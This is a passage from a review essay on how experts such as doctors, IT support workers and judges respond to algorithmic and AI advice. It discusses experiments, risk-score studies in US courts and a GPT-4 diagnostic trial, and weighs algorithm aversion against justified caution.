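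The researchers tested it with more than 1,100 online workers, on tasks such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm in a forum post. Participants placed a slider between two answers, saw advice labelled as coming from an AI or from people, and could then move the slider. The researchers counted a response as changed only if the slider moved by at least 3.5% of its width. People changed between 34% and 54.5% of their responses, depending on the task.

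The label affected whether participants used the advice. They more often used advice labelled as AI when judging paintings, photographs of cities and people's incomes, but preferred human advice about sarcasm. These preferences matched their beliefs about whether people or AI would be better at each task. But once participants had decided to use the advice, they changed their answers by about the same amount under either label. Vodrahalli and colleagues found similar results among dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion.

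The average weight on advice combines the two decisions:

$$\text{average weight} = \text{share of estimates changed} \times \text{average weight when changed}$$

If novices change 60% of their estimates and experts change 20%, and both groups move three-quarters of the way to the advice when they do, their average weights on the advice are 0.45 and 0.15. The experts keep their original estimate in four cases out of five and make a large change in the other, but the average alone might suggest that they move slightly towards the advice each time. Someone who watched an expert make only a few decisions could conclude that the expert never responds to advice.

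The distinction also matters for reducing under-reliance. If experts rarely use the advice at all, persuading them to change their answers more when they do use it will have little effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that the person's confidence, the confidence of the advice, and whether the advice agreed with the person's answer all affected the response. Experts' greater confidence could therefore stop them from using advice at all. But people have little reason to change an answer that the advice confirms, so an unchanged answer doesn't always mean they rejected the advice.

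### Experienced doctors who accept corrections

Other medical studies have found that experienced doctors accept correct advice at least as readily as their juniors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose middle-ear disease from 21 photographs of eardrums. Participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had invented the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

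The most experienced doctors, with at least 11 years of clinical work, improved from 69% to 80%. Those with five years or less improved from 61% to 73%. The experienced doctors gained slightly less but made fewer errors to begin with, so the advice eliminated a slightly larger share of their errors. This is evidence against the weak form of the claim, though years of clinical work are an imperfect measure of skill at examining ears.

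Hedman and colleagues also report that the most experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 56% to 36% on the three photographs with wrong suggestions, a larger drop in percentage points than in any other group. This contradicts their statement that wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors.

The confusion seems to come from the study's measure of automation bias, which divides the number of right diagnoses that people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. The researchers interpret only scores above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the most experienced doctors scored 0.9. But that score means these doctors abandoned about 47% of their right diagnoses when the advice was wrong. Medical students scored 1.4, which means they abandoned about 58%.

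A similar ratio for correct advice implies that the most experienced doctors kept about 40% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 50% for doctors with five years of experience or less. The most experienced doctors were therefore somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, though both kinds still had a clear influence on them. They would have done better by adopting every suggestion, since the fictitious AI was right 86% of the time and they were right 80%. No group saw the photographs twice without advice, so some of the changes may come from taking a second look.

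*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) found large changes among specialists too. It surveyed 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye about X-rays that might show a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The doctors first said whether they suspected one, then saw the output of an AI that was always right and said whether they would order a CT scan. In cases that were hard to see, doctors initially answered "no" 339 times, and in 211 of those instances (62%) they said they would order a CT scan after the AI's alert.

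The share of these hard cases in which emergency medicine specialists wanted a CT scan rose by 42.6 percentage points, compared with 36.1 points for general practitioners. But the survey asked different questions before and after the alert, and 30% of the answer pairs were logically inconsistent. When Cırıl and colleagues removed those pairs, the increase across all cases and doctors shrank from 18.6 points to 5.1. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but the specialists showed no sign of ignoring the alerts.

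In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) compared 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it. All the doctors received correct advice. Some believed it came from an AI and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist. On some of the images, arrows marked the relevant area.

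The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They may have gained less because they had little room to improve. With advice labelled as AI and arrows on the image, radiologists were right 94.6% of the time and the other doctors 86.8%.

Gaube and colleagues' study does not show that the radiologists were more easily influenced. It counted a diagnosis as right if the doctor agreed with the advice, and nobody diagnosed the X-rays before seeing the advice, so the radiologists may have agreed with it without being influenced by it. Comparing the labels is more informative, because the advice was the same under both. Radiologists were no less accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI, and they were more confident in their diagnoses. This is evidence against algorithm aversion among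 specialists, at least when the software makes no mistakes.

### Advice on some decisions but not others

If experts tire of checking advice, they might accept more of it when they receive less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. One group received AI advice every time. The other group received none on two randomly chosen decisions, and had read that the AI would give advice when it judged this beneficial.

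The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice. They classed as experts the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest. The experiment is therefore about people who see themselves as experts, not necessarily finance professionals.

| | Always received advice | Sometimes received none |
|---|---|---|
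| Self-rated experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who accepted it | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding some advice made self-rated experts more receptive. Other participants became slightly less receptive, but that drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016). Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to the missing advice, so their belief in their own skill seems to have mattered more than their accuracy.

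Among self-rated experts, however, the gaps in advice mainly prevented a decline in acceptance and did not raise it much. When their first answer was a poor option, those who sometimes received no advice accepted the AI's recommendation 60.6% of the time before the first gap and 67.2% afterwards, while acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% among those who always received advice.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Self-rated experts who sometimes received no advice reported less effort, at 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. But the researchers estimate that the lower effort raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gap.

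Contradiction may also have mattered. Where one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation for the alternative good option, even if the participant had already chosen well. Confident people may have lost patience with advice that contradicted their good answers. The researchers found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few self-rated experts to test.

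Because the advice was withheld at random, the advice that remained was no better on average, so the experiment measures only how people reacted to the gaps. Software for specialists could instead withhold its least certain predictions, which are the ones that made Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists less accurate. That might improve specialists' decisions even if they were no more willing to accept the remaining advice.

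## IT support workers at different levels of experience

Comparisons of experts with novices have found that experience sometimes makes people better at using advice and sometimes makes them reject it. Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, suggest that both effects are real and that people with moderate experience benefit most from an algorithm. They tested this on IT support workers at a large Indian technology company, who resolve "tickets", or requests for help with problems such as a forgotten password or a missing access permission.

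### Four tickets by hand and four with the tool

The company has a library of more than 7,000 "runbooks", each with step-by-step instructions for fixing a recurring problem. Workers can resolve about 90% of tickets by following the right runbook, but finding it can take half an hour. The company's engineers trained a tool on more than a million past tickets to list the runbooks that best match a new ticket. The worker picks a runbook and checks details such as the server address, and the tool then carries out the steps. A worker who doesn't want to use any of the listed runbooks can "release" the ticket to be resolved by hand later.

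The 153 participants were volunteers, though their managers had strongly encouraged them to take part. After an hour of training, they had four hours to work on eight tickets. Most received the same four problems twice, with details such as user names changed, and worked on them once by hand and once with the tool. The researchers randomly varied which method came first. The tool's top suggestion was right for about 90% of tickets, and the right runbook was always somewhere on its list, but nobody told the workers this.

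Allen and Choudhury measured experience by total years of work in IT, which ranged from 0 to 15 and averaged 6. They measured performance by whether the worker resolved the ticket, so their measure left out any time saved by the tool. A released ticket counted as unresolved, even if the worker could easily have resolved it by hand.

Workers resolved an average of 70.3% of tickets with the tool and 68.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the results varied widely between workers, as they did between the British mammogram readers.

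### How ability and aversion could produce a curve

Allen and Choudhury theorize that experience has two opposing effects. It makes people better at judging and using a suggestion, though each additional year improves this ability less than the last. It also makes people more averse to advice, a claim Allen and Choudhury base on earlier findings, such as national security professionals' heavy discounting of advice. The tool's benefit should therefore rise with experience until the loss from added aversion exceeds the gain from added ability, and then fall.

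The invented figures below show how this could work. Suppose that workers resolve 70 out of 100 tickets by hand, however experienced they are.

| Years of experience | Tickets the worker is able to resolve with the tool | Share of these the worker rejects through aversion | Tickets resolved with the tool | Gain over working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 60 | −10 |
| 4 | 80 | 5% | 76 | +6 |
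| 8 | 90 | 10% | 81 | +11 |
| 12 | 95 | 25% | 71 | +1 |

The worker with 12 years of experience is the most able but gains almost nothing from the tool. If that worker had rejected only 10% of the tickets, the tool would have helped resolve about 86, and the benefit would have kept rising.

### The estimated curve

To test for a curve in the real data, Allen and Choudhury estimated how the tool's effect on the chance of resolving a ticket depended on years of experience, *E*, and on the square of that number. In the version that adjusts for fixed differences between individuals, the result is

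$$\text{gain from the tool} = c + 0.085E - 0.006E^2$$

where *c* stands for a constant and adjustments for things like the order of the tickets. The first year of experience raises the gain by about 8 percentage points and the fifth by about 3, while the tenth lowers it by about 3. The peak comes at 0.085/(2 × 0.006), or roughly seven years. Other versions of the model put it at about eight.

Fitting an equation with a squared term can impose a curve on data that don't have one, so the researchers also fitted separate straight lines for low and high experience and used a machine-learning method that assumes no particular shape. Both methods showed a rise followed by a fall. The researchers also split the workers into four groups.

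| Years of IT experience | Workers | Effect of the tool, all tickets (percentage points) | Effect of the tool, first time seeing each ticket (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 | −29 |
| More than 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| More than 6, up to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| More than 9 | 38 | −5 | +5 |

Across all tickets, only the two middle groups did significantly better with the tool. The least experienced group did significantly worse, which Allen and Choudhury had not expected. For the most experienced, the difference could be due to chance.

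The last column leaves out repeated tickets, in case people found a problem easier the second time. Its results weaken the evidence for a curve, though Allen and Choudhury think they confirm the main result. The benefit for workers with three to six years of experience disappears, and the drop from 21 points to 5 between the two most experienced groups could be due to chance. These results are less precise because they use only about half the tickets. Still, the evidence that the tool hurt beginners is stronger than the evidence that its benefit declines with long experience.

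Senior workers also received harder tickets, as they do in their normal work. This probably doesn't explain the curve, because the tool was about equally accurate at every level of seniority. The curve also appeared among mid-level staff alone, who all received tickets from the same pool.

### Why the most experienced workers gained so little

Success with the tool rose with experience and then fell, and a lack of room for improvement can't easily explain that fall. If the most experienced workers gained little from the tool because they already resolved nearly every ticket by hand, success by hand should have risen strongly with experience, and success with the tool should have stayed high. But success by hand rose only slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

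The tool's log files show that workers often rejected correct suggestions. The top suggestion was correct for 90.2% of tickets, but workers picked the correct runbook for only 79.6%, so they would have been right more often by always taking the top suggestion. They followed about 84% of the correct top suggestions and 63% of the wrong ones. When they rejected a correct suggestion, they usually released the ticket without choosing any runbook. Both the least and the most experienced workers did this.

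Allen and Choudhury argue that the two groups had different reasons. The least experienced workers tended to release difficult tickets, which took colleagues at the same level about nine minutes longer to resolve than the tickets they attempted. The most experienced released tickets that took no longer than the ones they attempted, which suggests that difficulty was not the reason. Among tickets that workers did attempt, success with the tool rose steadily with experience, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for differences between individuals.

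This evidence is suggestive, but the paper describes these analyses as exploratory. Workers chose which tickets to attempt, and the most experienced may have picked those they expected the tool to handle well. The time a ticket takes is also a poor measure of risk, since a command that runs in seconds can shut down an important server.

In interviews, experienced workers mentioned this kind of risk. One with 13 years of experience said that the tool sometimes gave too little information to judge whether a runbook was right, and that "we cannot blindly run" it. Others felt responsible for what would happen if a server went down. The researchers had already told them that experienced staff often released tickets with correct suggestions, so the workers may partly have been justifying that result.

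The experienced workers' caution may have served the company well, even though it was under-reliance by the experiment's measure. If the tool is right nine times out of ten, running its suggestions unchecked is worthwhile on average only when a wrong run does less than nine times as much harm as a right run does good. The experiment treated a released ticket and a botched one as equally bad. In ordinary work, an experienced person who released a ticket could resolve it by hand, losing some time but avoiding the risk.

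The experiment also can't establish algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because no participants received the same suggestions from a colleague. Allen and Choudhury acknowledge that they can't tell whether experienced workers mistrusted the tool's advice or its ability to carry the advice out. Workers might agree with the suggested runbook but prefer to run it themselves. Older people's discomfort with technology is a less likely explanation, since all participants were between 23 and 35.

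### Where does a novice become an expert?

If the benefit of advice rises and then falls with experience, a study that compares only two groups can reach opposite conclusions depending on where it draws the line between them. The figures below show this by combining Allen and Choudhury's four groups in different ways. They are averages for all tickets, weighted by the number of tickets in each group.

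| Who counts as an expert | Effect of the tool on novices (percentage points) | Effect of the tool on experts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years' experience | −21 | +10 |
| More than 6 years' experience | −3 | +5 |
| More than 9 years' experience | +2 | −5 |

Experience seems essential for using the tool well when the cutoff between less and more experienced workers is three years, but seems to make workers use it less well when the cutoff is nine. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but excluding beginners makes it much larger. Workers with three to nine years of experience gained about 18 points, while those with more lost 5.

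Allen and Choudhury found some evidence that the most experienced workers rejected good suggestions more often than moderately experienced workers did, but little difference between the most and least experienced. A researcher who compared only the most and least experienced workers might therefore conclude that experience has no effect on whether people accept advice.

This could explain some of the disagreement between studies in other fields, but it is easy to overuse, because almost any two conflicting results will fit a curve if its peak can be chosen afterwards. The studies may also disagree because one tool was better than the other, or because one study measured skill and the other measured years of experience. A proper test needs at least three levels of experience, defined before anyone sees the results.

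### Evidence from other workplaces

*Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar pattern in an earlier set of experiments. In one, 429 sales agents were randomly assigned to an AI coach or a human one. Middle-ranked agents gained most from having the AI coach rather than the human one. Its feedback overloaded the lowest-ranked agents, and the highest-ranked were the most averse to it. In another experiment, low- and high-ranked agents did better when human managers passed on the AI's feedback than when the AI gave it to them directly. This comparison comes closer to testing algorithm aversion than the IT experiment did, although the managers may also have explained the feedback better.

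*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work declined slightly.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. An AI assistant drafted diagnoses of customers' problems and proposed solutions. Agents with low customer ratings before the experiment benefited most, while the top fifth received lower ratings than before and more of their customers came back with the same problem. The top agents were more sceptical of the assistant, and used and followed it less than others. When they used it, they spent more time away from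 the chat and replied more slowly later on, so the researchers suspect that it disrupted their way of working. If so, top agents had good reason to avoid it, and persuading them to use it more could have made their service worse.

Beginners benefited in customer service but not in IT support. According to *Verified, not generated* (2026), AI tends to narrow gaps between people when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and to do harm or widen gaps when users must decide for themselves what to accept. But both the IT beginners and the agents at Alibaba had to decide for themselves, so the difference may be that a beginner can read a drafted reply and see whether it makes sense, but can't tell much from a runbook label such as "Start AWS Cluster" about whether the runbook will fix the problem.

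In grocery delivery, by contrast, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work*, by Knight, Mitrofanov and Netessine, found that more experienced workers gained more from an algorithmic tool. The tool helps shoppers who work for the delivery company Instacart find products in a store, and it made them 3.29% more efficient on average. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) adds that less experienced shoppers relied on the tool more heavily but did not consistently do better. Because the trend is an average, the benefit could still have fallen among the longest-serving shoppers, but the result gives no sign that experience made people worse at using the tool.

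At Instacart, skill had a different effect from experience, because the tool also helped less skilled shoppers catch up with more skilled ones. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2024), in *Friend or Foe?*, also distinguish practice at a task from seniority. They studied medical chart coders, who convert patients' records into standard codes. Coders who had done more of the specific task gained more from AI, but senior coders gained less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to senior coders' lower trust in AI, which probably came from their broader responsibilities. This matches what the experienced IT workers said in interviews. Years of experience usually bring both practice and responsibility, so a curve based on years alone can't show which of them makes people reject advice.

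Whether experts seem to use a tool badly also depends on how researchers measure performance. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals half an hour to complete a data-analysis task with an AI agent. Those who left more of the work to the agent finished more of the task, but were also more likely to produce invalid results. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and so finished less. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but a score based only on finished work would have penalised the experts for checking.

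## Judges using risk scores

The IT workers used their tool for only four hours, which is too short to show whether they would come to rely on it or ignore it. American judges, by contrast, have for decades received scores that estimate defendants' risk of reoffending, and court files record their decisions in thousands of real cases.

Almost all of these tools are weighted checklists, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2019) in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Developers search court and police records for characteristics associated with later offending, such as age and previous convictions, and give each a number of points. A defendant's score is the total, which is often simple enough to work out by hand. Cutoffs divide the scores into categories such as low and high risk, and each category usually comes with a recommended action, which the judge can nearly always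 reject.

The scores predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite an assessment of six tools used to decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a randomly chosen defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court is compared with a randomly chosen one who did neither, the first has the higher score 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the study. Guessing would achieve 50%. A judge who knows more about the case could reasonably give such a score little weight.

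### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders. To free up prison beds, it aimed to divert a quarter of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and in 2002 it introduced a risk score statewide to help judges choose whom to divert. The score covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences and predicts whether they will be convicted of another felony within three years. Its inputs include age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record.

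The judge receives worksheets that a probation officer or prosecutor has filled in. The cover page shows the range of sentences that the state's guidelines recommend. Just below is a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which is ticked if the defendant's score is under the cutoff. The score itself is on a later page, given only as a number of points, with no estimate of the chance of reoffending.

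Stevenson and Doleac tested the box's influence by comparing defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups pose almost the same risk, but only the first has the box ticked, so judges who ignored the box would sentence both groups alike. But defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

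A separate score for sex offenders had a similar effect, but toward harsher punishment. It can raise the upper end of the recommended sentencing range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Defendants just above a cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

These results count against the strong form of the claim that experts ignore algorithmic advice, although it is less clear how the scores influenced sentencing. Virginia's judges must write a justification for any sentence outside the guidelines. A tick makes diversion acceptable under the guidelines, so a judge who already wanted to be lenient can do so without the paperwork. The tick may therefore have influenced judges as much by making leniency easier as by informing them about risk. The scores may also have influenced prosecutors, who can see them while negotiating guilty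 pleas, which accounted for roughly 88% of Virginia's felony convictions.

Judges still used a lot of discretion. They diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion, and they would have diverted some of those anyway. Judges could easily reject the recommendation because a sentence within the original range still complied with the guidelines.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the state adopted the score. Low-risk nonviolent offenders received shorter sentences and higher-risk ones received longer sentences, which left the overall incarceration rate unchanged. Someone looking only at that rate might have concluded that judges ignored the tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time,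 which the two researchers take as a sign that judges did not find them useful.

### Where Virginia's judges departed from the score

Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants tend to get high scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how the score changed the way judges treated defendants under 23 relative to older ones, and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

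| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of incarceration | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | +12% | +53% |

The judges' decisions shifted about a quarter as far as they would have if the judges had fully complied with the risk scores. This resembles a low weight on advice, although it is an average over many cases and judges. The judges protected young defendants from most of the score's effect, but still treated them more harshly than they would have without it.

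A judge who overrules a score in this way may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend but still think that a long sentence would be unjust. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They calculate that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

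Other departures are harder to defend. Judges could use their discretion to show mercy, but they did not do so equally. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that, in the Virginia research, Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the recommendations, which may reflect bias.

### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky made pretrial risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges significantly changed how they set bail, but that the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Risk scores also lost influence over time in Virginia.

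Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used the same reform to separate the influence of a prediction from that of a recommendation. Judges received the same predictions as before, but the recommendations attached to them changed. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. A judge who would otherwise have been lenient in 50 out of 100 such cases would then be lenient in 65 to 70.

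The prediction had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for judges, who could share the blame if someone they released on official advice committed a crime. This could also explain why sentences for rape fell overall after Virginia introduced a sex offender score, even though the score could only recommend harsher sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection to be more lenient. In interviews, many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

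However, an algorithm's recommendation may not protect judges from public blame. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. Respondents placed slightly more blame on a judge who had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation (by 9% of the scale) or rejected its recommendation of prison (6%) than on one who had decided alone. The difference between those two effects was not statistically significant, and neither effect appeared in a second experiment. Judges may still believe that a recommendation protects them, and Albright's explanation requires only that belief. They may also worry more about a political opponent's advertisement than about the average voter's opinion.

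Although recommendations had a large effect on borderline bail decisions, few more people went free, partly because many cases are not borderline and some defendants who received lenient bail could have paid for their release anyway. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, a report on Kentucky and Virginia, also found "tremendous variation among judges" in how closely they followed recommendations. The average effect could therefore be small even if some judges follow the scores closely while others ignore them completely.

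### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers had more control over who saw a score in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Greiner and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. Court staff numbered cases in order of arrival, and the researchers used these numbers to decide which cases came with the PSA, so the allocation was effectively random. They assigned cases for 30 months, from 2017 to 2019, and analyzed 1,891 cases.

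At a defendant's first hearing, the judge could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The PSA gave three risk scores and an overall recommendation. Whether or not the judge received the PSA, they had relevant information that the formula lacked, from a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes from the defence lawyer, who described the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

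According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it about 70% of the time. This figure alone doesn't show that the recommendation influenced them, because judges may have agreed with it about as often without seeing it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis, includes figures for decisions made without the PSA. In 54.1% of those cases, the judge and the PSA both favoured a signature bond, and in another 20.7%, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash. Agreement without the PSA was therefore between 54.1% and 79.3%, depending on how the remaining cases divided.

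The later analysis tested whether the PSA helped the judge predict which defendants would commit new offences or miss court. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but because the allocation was random, the researchers could still compare error rates between decisions made with and without the PSA. They found no significant difference.

That result is limited evidence that the PSA didn't influence judges, because the PSA could have improved some decisions and worsened others without changing the overall error rate. The trial could also have missed a modest improvement. If about 30% of defendants reoffend and half the cases come with a PSA, the margin of error on a difference between the groups is about 4 percentage points.

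The judge may also have been right not to follow the PSA more often. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that always following its recommendations would have led to a higher error rate than unaided decisions, and to unnecessary cash bail more often. No defendants in the trial had their bail set by the PSA alone, so this comparison relies more heavily on statistical assumptions.

The other limitation is the number of judges. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes that the 2020 analysis looked at only one. With 1,891 cases, researchers can estimate fairly well how that judge responded, but more cases would not tell them how other judges respond. Suppose that researchers pick *n* judges at random and all of them turn out to ignore a score. The smallest share of such judges in the whole profession that is compatible with this result, at the usual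 95% confidence level, is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is only 5% with one judge, 55% with five and 86% with 20. Even the 5% is optimistic, because the Dane County judge was not picked at random. Given how much judges varied in Kentucky and Virginia, a different judge might well have produced a different result.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer randomised trial of the PSA in Utah to develop a method for comparing decisions by judges alone, judges with the PSA and the PSA alone. It also notes that a defendant may stay in jail after a judge orders their release, for example because the arrest broke the terms of their release in another case. Jail populations can therefore understate how much a score has influenced judges.

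### Judges who say they ignore the scores

Interviews and observation in courts give a different impression from the outcome data. *Algorithms in practice* (2017), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares how web journalists and criminal justice professionals use algorithms. Christin told Stanford News (2017) that many judges and prosecutors do not use the scores available to them. According to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, legal professionals in her study feared that the technology could monitor their performance and limit their discretion.

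The strongest evidence that judges ignore risk scores comes from Pennsylvania, which introduced a sentencing tool in 2020. In *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Pruss concluded from interviews with 23 judges and other officials that judges "overwhelmingly ignore" the tool's recommendations.

Pennsylvania's judges may well have ignored their tool while Virginia's responded to theirs. The tools were different, and a recommendation can't affect a sentence if the judge never reads it. But judges' accounts of their own decisions are not always reliable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study in which judges said they set bail using many factors, such as employment and local ties, but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a simple rule using only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participating judges made decisions. Judges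 could be just as mistaken about whether a score influences them. To check, researchers could compare Pennsylvania defendants just above and just below a cutoff, as Stevenson and Doleac did in Virginia.

The 1975 result also suggests that judges are willing to take advice from people. Judges who follow prosecutors but reject risk scores might be averse to algorithms, or they might value prosecutors' knowledge of the case.

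### Are overrulings mistakes?

Differing aims are a good explanation for many departures from risk scores at sentencing, where judges are supposed to consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as risk. Bail is a better test of judges' predictions, because some places legally require them to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or reoffend. In one such place, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018, reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi) found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges tended to release high-risk people charged with minor offences and detain low-risk people charged with serious ones. A simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people.

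Stevenson and Doleac reply that such studies may overestimate judges' errors, since judges who dislike jailing teenagers at sentencing probably dislike it at bail hearings too, whatever the law says. This would explain lenient decisions for high-risk young people, but not as readily why judges detain low-risk people because the current charge looks serious. Error and reluctance to jail teenagers probably each account for some of the departures.

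Overruling the algorithm can also reflect skill. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 bail judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a very good predictor of misconduct. Both groups used information beyond the score, but only the more successful judges chose useful information. With so few judges, this evidence is only suggestive.

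Local conditions and professional standing also affect how judges use risk scores. A judge may believe that a defendant is low-risk but have no treatment programme to send them to. Garrett and Monahan (2020) call this possibility the treatment-resource hypothesis in *Judging Risk*. In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) argues that judges' concerns about legitimacy influence their use of pretrial scores.

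Research on courts offers much less evidence on the weak form of the claim, because it seldom compares judges by years of service. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the lack of research on differences between individual judges as a substantial gap. The scores' influence on judges in Kentucky and Virginia faded over time, but this isn't clear evidence that experience of judging matters, because the judges also gained experience with the scores and may have decided that the scores were not much help.

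In one laboratory study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, people without legal training predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. Laypeople can therefore also give such advice little weight. But they were making predictions in an experiment, while the judges were deciding real cases, so comparing the two doesn't establish which group gives a score more weight.

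## Physicians, lawyers and investors using language models

A risk score or diagnostic label gives an expert a conclusion with little or no supporting argument. A language model's answer is in prose, often includes reasons and sometimes sources, and depends on how the expert words the question.

A language model's explanations could help experts resist bad advice. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that an explanation can help a physician check the logic behind a suggested diagnosis. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

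### A chatbot that outscored its users

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would make physicians better at diagnosis. The experiment, run in late 2023, gave 25 randomly selected physicians from a group of 50 in the US access to ChatGPT Plus with GPT-4. All 50 could also use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate.

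The physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have seen them in training. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot.

The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 6 points. The chatbot alone scored 92% when the researchers entered the cases using a prompt they had refined beforehand.

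The physicians may have disregarded good advice, as specialists have done with other kinds of software. They may also have asked poor questions and never received the answers that scored 92%. One in five physicians given the chatbot had never used a language model. Those who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from the chatbot, while the others gained nothing. This fits the second explanation, but the margin of error on the 5-point gain is about 12 points either way.

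The trial doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because nobody recorded what the physicians thought before they consulted the chatbot. In the results, a physician who dismissed a good answer looks the same as one who never got a good answer. Sánchez also points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which include attachment to a first impression.

The scoring may also have favoured the chatbot. Graders gave points for correct evidence for and against each diagnosis, and physicians with the chatbot spent a median of under nine minutes on a case. A hurried physician may leave out things they know, while a chatbot can list the evidence in full within seconds.

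Seniority made little difference. With the chatbot, fully trained physicians (attendings) scored 0.5 points higher and physicians still in training (residents) scored 3 points higher. Either difference could be due to chance.

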